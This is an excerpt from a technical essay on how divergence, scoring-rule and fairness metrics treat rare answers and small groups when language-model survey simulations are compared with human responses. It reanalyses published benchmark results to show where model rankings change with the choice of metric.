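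If a model omits an answer with share e and weight w and moves that share to an answer with weight v, the penalty is (w + v) × e². With a weight of 10 on "keep current access" and 1 on the other two answers, error A scores 11 × 0.0025 = 0.0275 and error B still scores 0.005. The omission now counts more than five times as much as error B, and a model still does best by reporting 5%.

The penalty still shrinks with the square of the share. To penalise the loss of a 1% answer by 0.0275 as well, the evaluator would need a weight of 274. Setting each weight to one over the answer's share solves this, since omitting an answer with share e then adds e² × (1/e) = e, as in reverse KL. But the shares have to come from an earlier survey or another independent source. If the evaluator takes them from the respondents used for scoring, the weights depend on the outcomes again and the score may no longer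 be proper.

A more basic limitation is that these weights apply equally to overstatement and understatement. If 5% of people give an answer, a model that assigns it 10% gets the same penalty as a model that assigns it zero, whatever the weight. Forward KL is 0.017 for the first model and infinite for the second.

An evaluator who wants to keep that asymmetry can use the censored likelihood score, a weighted form of the logarithmic score. The evaluator chooses a set of minority answers in advance. If a respondent gave one of these, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for that answer. Otherwise, it is minus the logarithm of the total probability the model gave to answers outside the set. This is the ordinary logarithmic score with the common answers merged into one, so it is proper, and the penalty is still infinite if the model gives zero probability to a minority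 answer that a respondent gave.

A simpler version scores only the respondents who gave minority answers, using the model's relative probabilities among those answers. It ignores their total probability, and Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, warns that it is undefined when a forecast sets that total to zero, so it can't detect a model that omits all of these answers. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) shows that adding a proper score for the total probability fixes the general method.

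#### When the rare answer is missing from the sample

Weights can't supply information that the sample lacks. If no observation falls in the weighted region, the forecast that gives that region the least probability gets the best score. Lerch and colleagues tested this with samples of 100 observations from a distribution in which extreme values were fairly common. As they raised the threshold, statistical tests based on two of the weighted scores more often favored a forecast that made extreme values too rare over a better one.

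The same will happen in small surveys. More than half of all samples of 30 people contain nobody who gives a 2% answer, and in each of those samples a heavy weight on that answer increases the advantage of a model that omits it. The score is still right on average, but it may take many questions for these errors to average out. Lerch and colleagues conclude that weighted scores generally do little to help detect the better of two forecasts, and that the plain logarithmic score is often competitive. So there seems little reason to weight a logarithmic score merely to detect omissions, which it already penalises heavily. Weights are more useful with squared error, which otherwise barely penalises omissions of rare answers.

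### Five proper scores as training rewards

In theory, a model should end up reporting the same probabilities whichever strictly proper score it is trained to maximise. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this by training five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to forecast yes/no questions about news events, changing only the reward. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their spread. The data were 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions, of which 28.5% resolved to yes.

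Three of the rewards were the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. The other two rewards came from the beta family, which weights decision thresholds between 0% and 100%. Beta(8,8) gives most weight to thresholds near 50%, and Beta(2,8) to those near 12%. On a yes/no question, Beta(2,8) penalises reporting a 0% chance of "yes" when the truth is 5% about 24 times as much as reporting 65% when the truth is 60%. The Brier score penalises the two errors equally.

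Lower is better in the first three columns of the next table. Calibration error is the gap between forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. The last column is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

| Reward | Logarithmic penalty | Brier score | Calibration error | Correct ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
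| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Beta(8,8) did worst of the five on the first three measures. Its logarithmic penalty was barely better than the untrained model's, although its Brier score clearly improved. This fits a reward that barely penalizes errors at low probabilities, but with one training run it could also be chance.

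The differences between the logarithmic and Brier rewards are smaller, and only some persisted when Turtel and colleagues repeated both conditions with three random seeds. Models trained on the logarithmic score had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the two groups were equally good at ordering events. The log-trained models remained better calibrated, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066. The contrast was more consistent in a statistical breakdown of the errors. Forecasts from the Brier-trained models contained more information about outcomes, while those from the log-trained models had less systematic bias and less random variation.

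The experiment is good evidence that proper scores aren't interchangeable when training is finite, though it covers one base model and the training runs also differed in how much text they generated. It is weak evidence about rare answers because Turtel and colleagues didn't report results separately for unlikely events and clipped all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Clipping capped the logarithmic penalty at about 6.9, so the experiment didn't test the infinite penalty, which is the biggest difference between the logarithmic score and the others.

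## What fairness metrics teach about small groups

Fairness researchers have to decide how much small groups of people, such as job applicants over 60, should count, just as forecasters have to decide how much a rare outcome should count. Some fairness metrics multiply a failure by the size of the group it affects, others compare rates as a ratio, and others count only the group that fares worst. Each behaves like one of the divergences. An evaluator who scores a model separately for each demographic group also has to choose one of these designs to combine the scores.

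### Gaps weighted by a group's size

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, test systems that accept or reject people. For each group they calculate

weighted gap = group's share of the population × |group's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate|

A system passes if no group's weighted gap exceeds a limit. Suppose a system accepts 70% of people overall but only 30% of a group that makes up 2% of the population. The gap is 0.40, and multiplying it by the group's share of the population gives a weighted gap of 0.008.

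| Group's share of the population | Weighted value of a 0.40 gap | Largest gap allowed with a limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 0.008 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.004 | any |

With that limit, a system could reject every member of a 1% group and still pass.

Total variation (TV) treats answers the same way. If 2% of people give an answer and a model moves 40% of that share to other answers, TV is also 0.008.

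Kearns and colleagues accept that their definition lets an auditor ignore very small groups, and they defend it on statistical grounds. In a sample of 1,000 people, a 2% group has about 20 members, so an acceptance rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Multiplying by the group's share of the population reduces that error to about 0.2 points, compared with 1.1 points for a group that makes up half the population. The weighted gap is therefore most precise for the smallest groups, even though their raw gaps are the least precise. But the weighting also shrinks any real gap by the same factor as the error.

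### Ratios between rates

The four-fifths rule in US employment law treats a hiring procedure as likely to have an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer who hires 50% of one group's applicants and 30% of another's has a ratio of 0.6 and fails. The ratio is the same whether the second group makes up half of the applicants or 2%.

(Four federal agencies adopted the guidelines that contain the rule in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has since concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law, and National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the government planned to rescind them from January 2027.)

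An evaluator can apply the rule to answers by dividing each answer's share in the model by its share among people and treating the result as a selection rate. In the car-free streets example, "keep current access" has a rate of zero under error A, so the ratio is 0 and error A fails. Under error B, "expand with exemptions" has a rate of 0.86 and "expand broadly" has a rate of 1.08, so the ratio is 0.79 and error B narrowly fails too. The two ratios are far apart, whereas TV is 0.05 for both errors.

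Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, use a logarithmic version to check search results on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. For each group,

skew = log(share of the top results / desired share)

In their example, men make up 40% of qualified candidates but only 20 of the top 100 results. The skew for men is the natural log of 0.5, or −0.69. The paper prints −0.3, the base-10 value. A group whose share falls from 2% to 1% has the same skew. They call the lowest skew over all groups MinSkew, and it corresponds to the largest log ratio over answers.

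The next table shows how three metrics score a model that halves the share of people who say yes to a yes/no question.

| | "Yes" falls from 40% to 20% | "Yes" falls from 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.105 | 0.004 |
| Largest log ratio | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Forward KL weights each answer's log ratio by the answer's human share. The penalty therefore depends on relative loss, but the same relative loss counts for less when fewer people chose the answer. The exception is when the model's share falls to zero for an answer that some people chose, which makes the penalty infinite however few they are.

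LinkedIn's other metric shows how little a group's absence can affect a score. To score a whole ranked list with one number, Geyik and colleagues averaged a KL divergence over every cut-off in the list, with more weight on the top. They put the share of results in the numerator, which makes it reverse KL. If a group should make up 5% of the results but doesn't appear, MinSkew is minus infinity, while the KL divergence at that cut-off can be as low as 0.051.

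Their re-ranking method has a similar gap. It aims to give each group at least its desired share of the top results, rounded down to a whole number. On a first page of 25 results, the minimum for any group with a desired share below 4% is therefore zero.

Ratios are also unreliable for small groups. Suppose an employer picks half of all applicants at random. The selection rate for a group of ten applicants has a 17% chance of falling below four-fifths of the overall rate, compared with 2% for a group of 100.

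### The worst-off group

A third design scores a model by its average loss on whichever group it serves worst:

worst-group loss = maximum over groups of the group's average loss

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) connects this to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging social arrangements by how the worst-off group fares. The paper also gives a practical reason to focus on that group. People whom a system serves badly tend to stop using it, so the next version has less data about them and may serve them even worse. In one simulation, two groups start with equal numbers and equally accurate predictions, but chance gives one slightly less data, and after 500 rounds that group has almost disappeared.

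Their analysis also shows that the loss function matters. Suppose half of the users are at −1 on some scale and half are at +1, and the system has to choose a single number. With squared error, the best choice is 0, and it moves only to −0.02 if the first group grows to 51%. With absolute error, the best choice jumps to −1 as soon as the first group is larger. TV also uses absolute differences, which is why it favours dropping a minority answer when there are few respondents.

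*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) measured how much average and worst-group accuracy can differ. One model, which classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, was right 94.8% of the time on average but only 41.1% of the time for the worst of four groups defined by gender and hair colour. The smallest group, blond men, made up less than 1% of the training photographs, so getting every one wrong would lower average accuracy by less than a percentage point.

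Training the model to minimise the worst group's loss made no difference at first, because the model had already memorised the training photographs. When Sagawa and colleagues also limited how closely it could fit them, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% and average accuracy was 93.5%. Compared with the first model, accuracy was 46 points higher in the worst group and 1.3 points lower on average. That trade seems clearly worthwhile, but someone who looked only at the average would have picked the first model.

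### Combining scores from several groups

An evaluator who calculates a divergence for each demographic group has to combine the results. Suppose one group makes up 90% of the population and another makes up 10%.

| | TV for the 90% group | TV for the 10% group | Size-weighted mean | Equal-weight mean | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven model | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.085 | 0.225 | 0.40 |
| Even model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

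The uneven model wins under size weighting and loses under the other two methods.

Size weighting counts every person equally and limits how much a noisy score from a small group can move the result. It suits an evaluator who wants to know how well a model describes a typical person's group. But a developer can offset a large loss of accuracy for a small group with a small gain for the majority. If the uneven model's TV improves from 0.05 to 0.04 for the majority and worsens from 0.40 to 0.49 for the minority, its size-weighted mean doesn't change.

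Equal weighting makes that trade much less attractive, but its effect depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. If the evaluator splits the majority into nine groups of 10% each, all with a TV of 0.05, the equal-weight mean falls from 0.225 to 0.085. The worst-group score stays at 0.40, but a model with a TV of 0.40 for every group would get the same score.

Hashimoto and colleagues' training method, distributionally robust optimisation, offers a range of settings between the size-weighted mean and the worst group. It considers every population whose chi-square divergence from the real one is at most r, and takes the highest average loss among them. The chi-square divergence is the sum of (new share/real share − 1)² × real share. For the uneven model, a larger r lets the small group make up more of the population:

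| r | Share of the small group in the worst population | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.085 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.295 |
| 9 or more | 100% | 0.40 |

The full method reweights individuals, so the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, and only has to choose the size of the smallest group to protect. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that r = (1/a − 1)² is enough to protect any group whose share of the population is at least a. For a 10% group, r is 81, far more than this example needs. The bound works because a large group can't differ too much from the population it belongs to, as *Distributionally Robust Data Join* (2022) explains.

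The drawback of reweighting individuals is that the people in the worst population may have nothing in common except that the model got them wrong. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this by defining the groups in advance. Kearns and colleagues also restrict the groups an auditor may consider, because any imperfect system is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies.

#### When the pooled answers look right

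All of these methods need a separate score for each group. In Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that swaps two equal groups' shares of 80% and 20%, the pooled TV is zero, but TV is 0.6 within each group, so all three methods of combining the scores give 0.6. (TV is convex, so the pooled score can be lower than the size-weighted mean but never higher.)

Splitting people by one trait at a time may not reveal the error either. Kearns and colleagues imagine a population that divides evenly by race and gender, and a system that accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts 50% of each race and each gender, so every gap is zero. But it accepts everyone in two of the four combinations and nobody in the other two, so each has a weighted gap of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, because 18 yes/no traits produce 262,144 of them. Kearns and colleagues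 also show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can find the unfairly treated combinations in every case.

### Which groups models match best

Studies from 2025 and 2026 agree that models match some groups better than others, though they don't agree on which.

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) asked five models for percentages without mentioning any group, then compared the replies with each group's answers. On questions about science and health, the average alignment score, which uses the Wasserstein distance, ranged from 69.7 out of 100 for Central Africa to 86.3 for Western Europe. Without the weakest model, OLMo-2-7B, this gap narrows to 12 points. Claude 3.5 reversed the order, scoring 85.5 for Central Africa and 83.2 for Western Europe.

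They then fitted a regression on the pooled data from all groups to adjust a model's percentages towards human ones. This raised the average score for Central Africa to 81.1 but lowered the score for Australia and New Zealand from 85.6 to 82.6. An average over all groups shows only the improvement. Few of the changes for individual groups were statistically significant, because each group had only four to six test examples.

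On US political questions, the same study found an average score of 83.9 for moderates, 80.7 for very liberal people and 76.8 for very conservative people. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) also found that predictions of average opinion were best for moderates and worsened towards either extreme. Part of this may be arithmetic, since a model that predicts the national average for everyone will be most accurate for the groups closest to that average.

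That study found no significant difference in accuracy between men and women, but errors in simulated votes can differ widely between groups. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two models the profiles of real respondents to the American National Election Studies and asked how each person had voted. For the 2020 election, both models were right about 85% of the time, and their overall Democratic shares were off by 3.1 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 1.4 points (Llama-3.1-8B). The models overstated the Democratic share among Native American voters by 13.5 and 13.6 points, but both were within one point for Black voters.

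The more consistent errors affected large groups. Claude understated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points in all three elections in the study and overstated it among women, so the errors partly cancelled in the total. The choice of fairness metric decides whether these errors look more serious than the error for Native Americans. Native Americans were 89 of the 5,141 respondents in 2020, so their size-weighted error is about 0.002, compared with about 0.05 for men, who made up roughly half of the sample. A worst-group score would instead rank the error for Native Americans first.

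Qi and colleagues also tried to reduce these errors. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut Claude's largest gender error by 42%, but leaving out race raised its error for Black voters from less than one point to 18.5 points. Telling the model not to under-represent the voter's racial community roughly doubled its error for Native Americans, from 12.4 to 25.8 points, because that error was already an overstatement.

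A model may also score well on average over groups without capturing how the groups differ. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) divided World Values Survey respondents into more than 600 small groups by country, age, education and other traits. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, in 164 combinations of model version, question and method of asking. The median accuracy, which is 1 minus the mean normalised Wasserstein distance, was 0.83, but giving every group the same average answer did at least as well in 157 of the 164 combinations.

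To test for group differences directly, they measured the distance between each pair of groups in the survey and in the model's answers, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The median was only 0.06, so the models hardly reproduced which groups resembled each other. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because chance differences between small survey groups affect the survey distances but not the model's. Still, this noise alone is unlikely to explain such a low correlation. The study covers four questions in five countries.

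Differences between groups can also be too small to show up on any one question. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 judgements of what is reasonable in law. Strong alignment with one group was rare on single questions, but small differences in the same direction became detectable when added up over all 25.

Small groups don't always fare worst. *Mind the Gap* tested whether GPT-4o mini finds negative or positive descriptions of Indian religious groups more plausible. It favoured the negative ones most strongly for Shia and Sunni Muslims, but favoured positive ones for Sikhs and Christians, who are also minorities in India. (This is a test of stereotypes, so it doesn't show how well the model matches each group's opinions.)

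### Noise in the worst group's score

A worst-group error rate tends to be too high because it is the largest of several noisy estimates. Suppose a model's true error is 0.10 for every group, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.03. The highest estimate will average about 0.146 with ten groups and about 0.167 with 50. The model will appear less accurate for some groups even though it is equally accurate for all of them, and dividing people into finer groups will widen the apparent gap.

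Qi and colleagues tested for this by randomly reassigning the gender labels within each racial group 1,000 times, which keeps the group sizes but removes any real link to gender. With the real labels, Claude's worst-group error across groups defined by race and gender was 0.139 for 2012 and 0.143 for 2020. Only about 1% of the shuffles for 2012 produced an error as high as the real one, but almost all of those for 2020 did. The 2012 error was therefore evidence of a problem with some combination of race and gender, but the 2020 error was not, even though it was slightly larger.

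The result for Native Americans is more solid, since the 95% confidence intervals for both models exclude zero, but it still calls for some caution. The group stands out because its error was the largest of several, so an ordinary interval overstates the certainty. The agreement between the two models is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because both were tested on the same 89 respondents. If those respondents were unusually Republican for their profiles, both models would be wrong in the same direction.

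Reporting an interval for every group is the minimum safeguard. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) recommends interpreting results for small groups cautiously and using bootstrap intervals, which come from recalculating the score on many random resamples of the data. An evaluator could also rank groups by the lower end of their intervals, so that a group counts as badly served only if the evidence is strong.

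Sagawa and colleagues make the opposite adjustment in training. They add a term proportional to 1/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, because models tend to do worse on new members of small groups than on the ones they trained on. Assuming that a model does poorly on a small group makes sense for a developer who wants to avoid neglecting it, but an evaluator who wants to avoid false accusations has reason to wait for evidence.

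But waiting for evidence brings back a milder form of size weighting, because a small group then needs a larger error to count as the worst. The only way to avoid this is to collect more data. Survey researchers can recruit extra members of small groups, then use weights to correct for the oversampling when they estimate national totals. Interviewing about 360 Native American voters instead of 89 would halve the standard error for that group.

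## How much the choice of metric changes published results

Published results suggest that TV and JS usually rank models in the same order, so an evaluator can probably use either despite their different omission penalties. Other pairs of metrics disagree more, sometimes about whether a simulated panel does better than a guess that ignores the question.

### SimBench under other metrics

Hu and colleagues scored 45 models on SimBench using TV. For eight of those models, they also reported JS and a rank correlation, which compares the order of the answers from most to least popular.

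| | Rank correlation | TV | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.057 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 0.648 | 0.195 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.646 | 0.209 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.623 | 0.211 | 0.069 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.620 | 0.216 | 0.069 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 0.621 | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 0.609 | 0.230 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.593 | 0.231 | 0.085 |

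(These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.)

GPT-4.1 is third on TV but fifth on JS, behind both DeepSeek models. The gap between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 is too small for this to count as a real reversal, since their overall SimBench scores are 34.55 and 34.52, with standard errors of nearly half a point. Their order also changes within TV, where DeepSeek-R1 is ahead by 0.001 on whole populations and behind by 0.006 on demographic groups.

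The published correlation of 0.92 between TV and JS probably comes from individual questions rather than model rankings, since the correlation across the eight models in the table is 0.98. The same seems true of TV and rank correlation, where the published figure is −0.57 but the eight models give −0.93. Averaging over thousands of questions hides a good deal of disagreement between the metrics on individual questions.

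None of this shows how the models would rank under forward KL, which penalises omissions far more heavily. SimBench prompts instruction-trained models for whole-number percentages, so a model that rounds a rare answer's share down to 0 would get an infinite score under forward KL.

Rescaling TV changes the order more than replacing it with JS does. For each question, the SimBench score is

S = 100 × (1 − TV / average TV of an even split on that dataset)

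An error of 0.05 lowers a SimBench score by 10 points on a dataset where the even split is off by 0.50 on average, and by 25 points where it is off by 0.20. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has a slightly lower average total variation (TV) than Gemma-3-12B-IT, 0.263 against 0.267, but scores two points lower on SimBench, 16.6 against 18.6. Three other models have the same average TV, 0.283, but score 15.9, 13.3 and 11.3.

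The mix of questions also affects results. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The trained versions scored up to 40 points higher on questions where people mostly agreed, and lower on the questions that divided people most. A benchmark with more divisive questions would therefore favour base models. Some of this difference may come from how the models were asked, because the base models' scores came from token probabilities and the trained models' from stated percentages.

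### Simulated panels against a bell curve

Metrics disagree more when an evaluator compares simulated respondents with a simple baseline. *RADIUS* (Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting scores for both the order of the answers and their shares. For order, it uses a rank correlation and "top rank match", which is 1 if the simulated respondents' most popular answer is also people's most popular answer, or statistically tied with it, and 0 otherwise. For shares, it uses TV and a chi-square test of whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution.

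The study used panels of 1,000 personas built from three sources: answers to social science surveys, film critics' reviews and online purchase histories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as each persona. The baseline is a bell curve over the answer options, regardless of the question's content. The next table compares this baseline with the personas built from survey answers. The first survey is the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, and the others are Pew surveys from OpinionQA.

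| | Top rank match: personas / baseline | TV | JS | Wasserstein (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.70 / 0.45 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.09 / 0.05 | 0.38 / 0.38 |
| Food and medicine | 0.74 / 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.48 / 0.66 |
| Family and relationships | 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.57 / 0.38 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 1.10 / 0.69 |
| Politics | 0.65 / 0.36 | 0.28 / 0.31 | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.35 / 0.57 |

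Higher is better for top rank match, and lower is better for the other metrics. The personas beat the baseline on every metric for politics but on none for family. On the other two surveys, the winner depends on the metric. For food and medicine, the baseline is slightly ahead on TV and JS but clearly behind on Wasserstein distance, probably because the personas' answers concentrate on one or two options close to the popular ones, while the baseline's bell curve stays in the middle of the scale even when opinion is not centered there. On the General Social Survey, the baseline's lead is statistically significant under JS but not under TV.

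Łajewska and colleagues count it as an advantage of ranking metrics that they separate personas from the baseline more clearly. That is an advantage only if the personas are better for the researcher's purpose. A researcher who wants to know which answer is most popular should prefer the personas on three of the four surveys. A researcher who wants to know what share of people chose each answer would do better with the bell curve than with the language model's personas on the General Social Survey, and a metric that shows this is working properly.

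### Rescoring six questions

Łajewska and colleagues also printed how many people and how many simulated respondents gave each answer to six questions, so we can apply metrics they didn't use. In the next table, JS is in nats, and forward KL uses the Laplace estimator, which adds one to each of the panel's counts. The last two columns give the share of people whose answer the panel never gave and the share whose answer the panel gave less than a tenth as often as people did.

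| Question | Top rank match | TV | JS | Forward KL | Never given | Under a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with social life | 1 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.77 | 4.5% | 35% |
| Choosing healthy food | 0 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 2.0% | 14% |
| Spending on big cities | 1 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.03 | 0 | 42% |
| Same-sex relations | 1 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 1.75 | 10.4% | 45% |
| Limiting sugar | 0 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
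| Choice between two statements | 0 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The panels get a perfect top-choice score on exactly the three questions where they neglect the most people. On same-sex relations, 35% of people gave the first answer, which is "always wrong" in the General Social Survey, but only two of the 1,000 simulated respondents did. None of them gave either of the two intermediate answers, yet the panel's rank correlation was still 0.97 because those answers were already the least popular. In the car-free streets example, errors A and B keep the answers in the right order, so they get perfect scores on both ranking metrics. An evaluator who wants minority answers to count can't rely on either metric.

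(The rank correlation here runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling. Łajewska and colleagues describe 0 as no correlation, but under their formula 0 means a complete reversal and no correlation is 0.5.)

A top-choice error can also be small. On the last question, people preferred the first statement by 53% to 46% and the panel preferred the second by 54% to 45%, so no share is off by more than about eight points. The chi-square test still rejects this panel, as it does all six, because with thousands of respondents it detects even small differences.

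In the question about healthy food, the weight of one neglected answer depends heavily on the metric. The first answer has a share of 12.2% among people and 0.5% in the panel. It accounts for 31% of the TV score, 68% of JS and 78% of forward KL. A reader who saw only the JS score of 0.05 would have little reason to suspect that an answer given by about one person in eight was nearly absent from the panel.

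On the same question, the floor determines whether forward KL ranks the panel above or below a trivial guess that splits evenly over the six answers. The even split has a TV of 0.38, twice the panel's 0.19. Its forward KL is 0.44, which is also worse than the panel's 0.32 under the Laplace estimator. Without a floor, the panel's forward KL is infinite, because 51 of the 2,537 people gave one of two answers that no simulated respondent gave. The even split has the better forward KL once the floor is below about 0.000007, and some published floors are lower than that.

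Chance can't explain the larger gap, because an accurate panel of 1,000 independent respondents would almost never miss an answer with a 1.8% share. It would miss one with a 0.2% share about 14% of the time. The method of asking could be partly responsible. Łajewska and colleagues set the model to give its most likely answer every time, so a persona with a 30% chance of choosing an answer never chooses it if another answer is more likely. Doudkin's empty answers also came from personas that picked answers instead of giving probabilities.

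Łajewska and colleagues chose the six questions to illustrate metrics disagreeing, so they can't show how often it happens. A larger test in the same paper gives a better idea. The team reproduced another group's simulator, a language model fine-tuned on the World Values Survey, and scored it before and after fine-tuning. TV improved on 82.5% of the questions, but on 45.9% of those, the fine-tuned model still put the wrong answer first. Some of these errors may be as mild as the one about the two statements.

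### A competition that dropped cross-entropy

A change of metric can affect what developers build. In the Learning with Disagreements competitions, teams predict how people's judgements of a text will differ, for example over whether a reply is ironic. Earlier editions scored predictions by cross-entropy, which ranks systems in the same order as forward KL. The third edition replaced it with the Manhattan distance (twice TV) for categories and the Wasserstein distance for ratings (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*).

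They made the change because of an analysis by Rizzi and colleagues (2024). By their account, the analysis found that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that the Manhattan and Euclidean distances suit yes/no labels better. Rizzi and colleagues also warned that the metrics they examined had limitations with more than two labels.

Cross-entropy can be confusing to read. If readers split evenly over whether a reply is ironic, a perfect prediction scores 0.69. If they all agree and a system gives their label only 60%, it scores 0.51, which looks better. Forward KL scores these two cases 0 and 0.51, without changing the order of the systems. This problem is therefore a reason to report forward KL, but it doesn't by itself justify a metric with a much smaller omission penalty.

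Like TV, the new metrics also favour dropping rare answers when samples are small. The irony dataset has about five judges per text, so a system scores best by predicting zero for any label that fewer than 13% of all readers would give. The Euclidean distance has the same fault on yes/no labels, where it is proportional to TV, but squaring it would fix this. The problem is less clear for two of the other datasets, in which the same four people judged every text. A system can learn the habits of those four, and if they are the whole target, there is no wider population to misrepresent.

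At least one team, PromotionGo, trained directly on the new metric by using absolute error as its loss. It tied for first place on the irony data, with a Manhattan distance of 0.428 against the other winner's 0.422. It also used extra translated data and averaged several models, so the loss may not explain its success. Still, with five judges per text, training on this loss rewards predicting zero for rare judgements.

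The competition's second task, predicting each judge's own label, rewards leaving out minority views even more clearly. On the irony data, a baseline that always gives the most common label was wrong 31.6% of the time, and only the winning team did significantly better. Another team, BoN Appetite, was wrong 41.4% of the time, although it beat the corresponding baseline on the distribution task, scoring 0.466 against 0.518 (lower is better). Leonardelli and colleagues' overall leaderboards use only the new metrics, so they don't show how cross-entropy would have ranked the teams.

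### Reversals in 2026

Some recent comparisons report enough scores to show where rankings change. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models to predict the answers of people with given demographic traits. The table shows results for the General Social Survey when the models gave a probability for each possible answer. JS compares each model's pooled answers with the population's. The other scores compare each prediction with one person's actual answer. The last row is a lookup table that predicts a person's answer from the answers of other people with similar traits.

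| | JS | Wasserstein (steps) | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.011 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.017 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.016 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| Lookup table | – | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama-3.3-70B ranks first on the Wasserstein distance and third on the logarithmic and Brier scores. The gaps among the top three are small, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal. Llama-3.1-8B ranks last on every metric.

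The contrast between JS and the other columns matters more. The model with a near-perfect JS of 0.011 predicts individuals slightly worse than a lookup table does. The models get the overall shares about right but exaggerate how much people's traits determine their answers. Political views explain about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but between 60% and 69% of the variation in the models' answers.

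Accuracy can miss a large improvement in a method. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 58.7% of the time when asked for a single answer and 58.3% when asked for probabilities. A researcher who chose by accuracy would see no reason to ask for probabilities, but the single answers gave a pooled distribution much further from the human one, with a JS of 0.090 against 0.011 for probabilities.

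The clearest reversal comes from ratings of emotion. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models rate 2,000 texts on three five-point scales, such as unpleasant to pleasant. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, had lower average errors than GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but their ratings correlated less with people's on all three scales. Qwen3-8B had the lowest error, 0.41 points against 0.51 for GPT-5.4-mini, and the lowest correlations, because it kept its ratings close to the middle. Their standard deviation was between 0.24 and 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people. If most texts are fairly neutral, ratings near the middle have a low average error even though they understate the emotion in the few that aren't.

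Inoshita and colleagues say the same split appears in a second dataset, where models choose from 28 emotion labels, but their detailed results don't show it. Qwen3-8B has both the best JS there and the highest average correlation with people across the emotions (0.32, against 0.30 for GPT-5.4-mini).

Large differences between methods often survive a change of metric. On those 28 labels, a much smaller model trained on the dataset had a JS of 0.30, against 0.45 for the best of the four, and tracked people's disagreement about twice as well. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* compared 14 training methods on six datasets under six metrics. Training on each person's label, or on the shares of people who gave each label, worked best across the metrics. These methods also beat training directly on some of the metrics, so PromotionGo's approach may not be the best way to do well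 on a chosen score.

### Data needed to rescore a model

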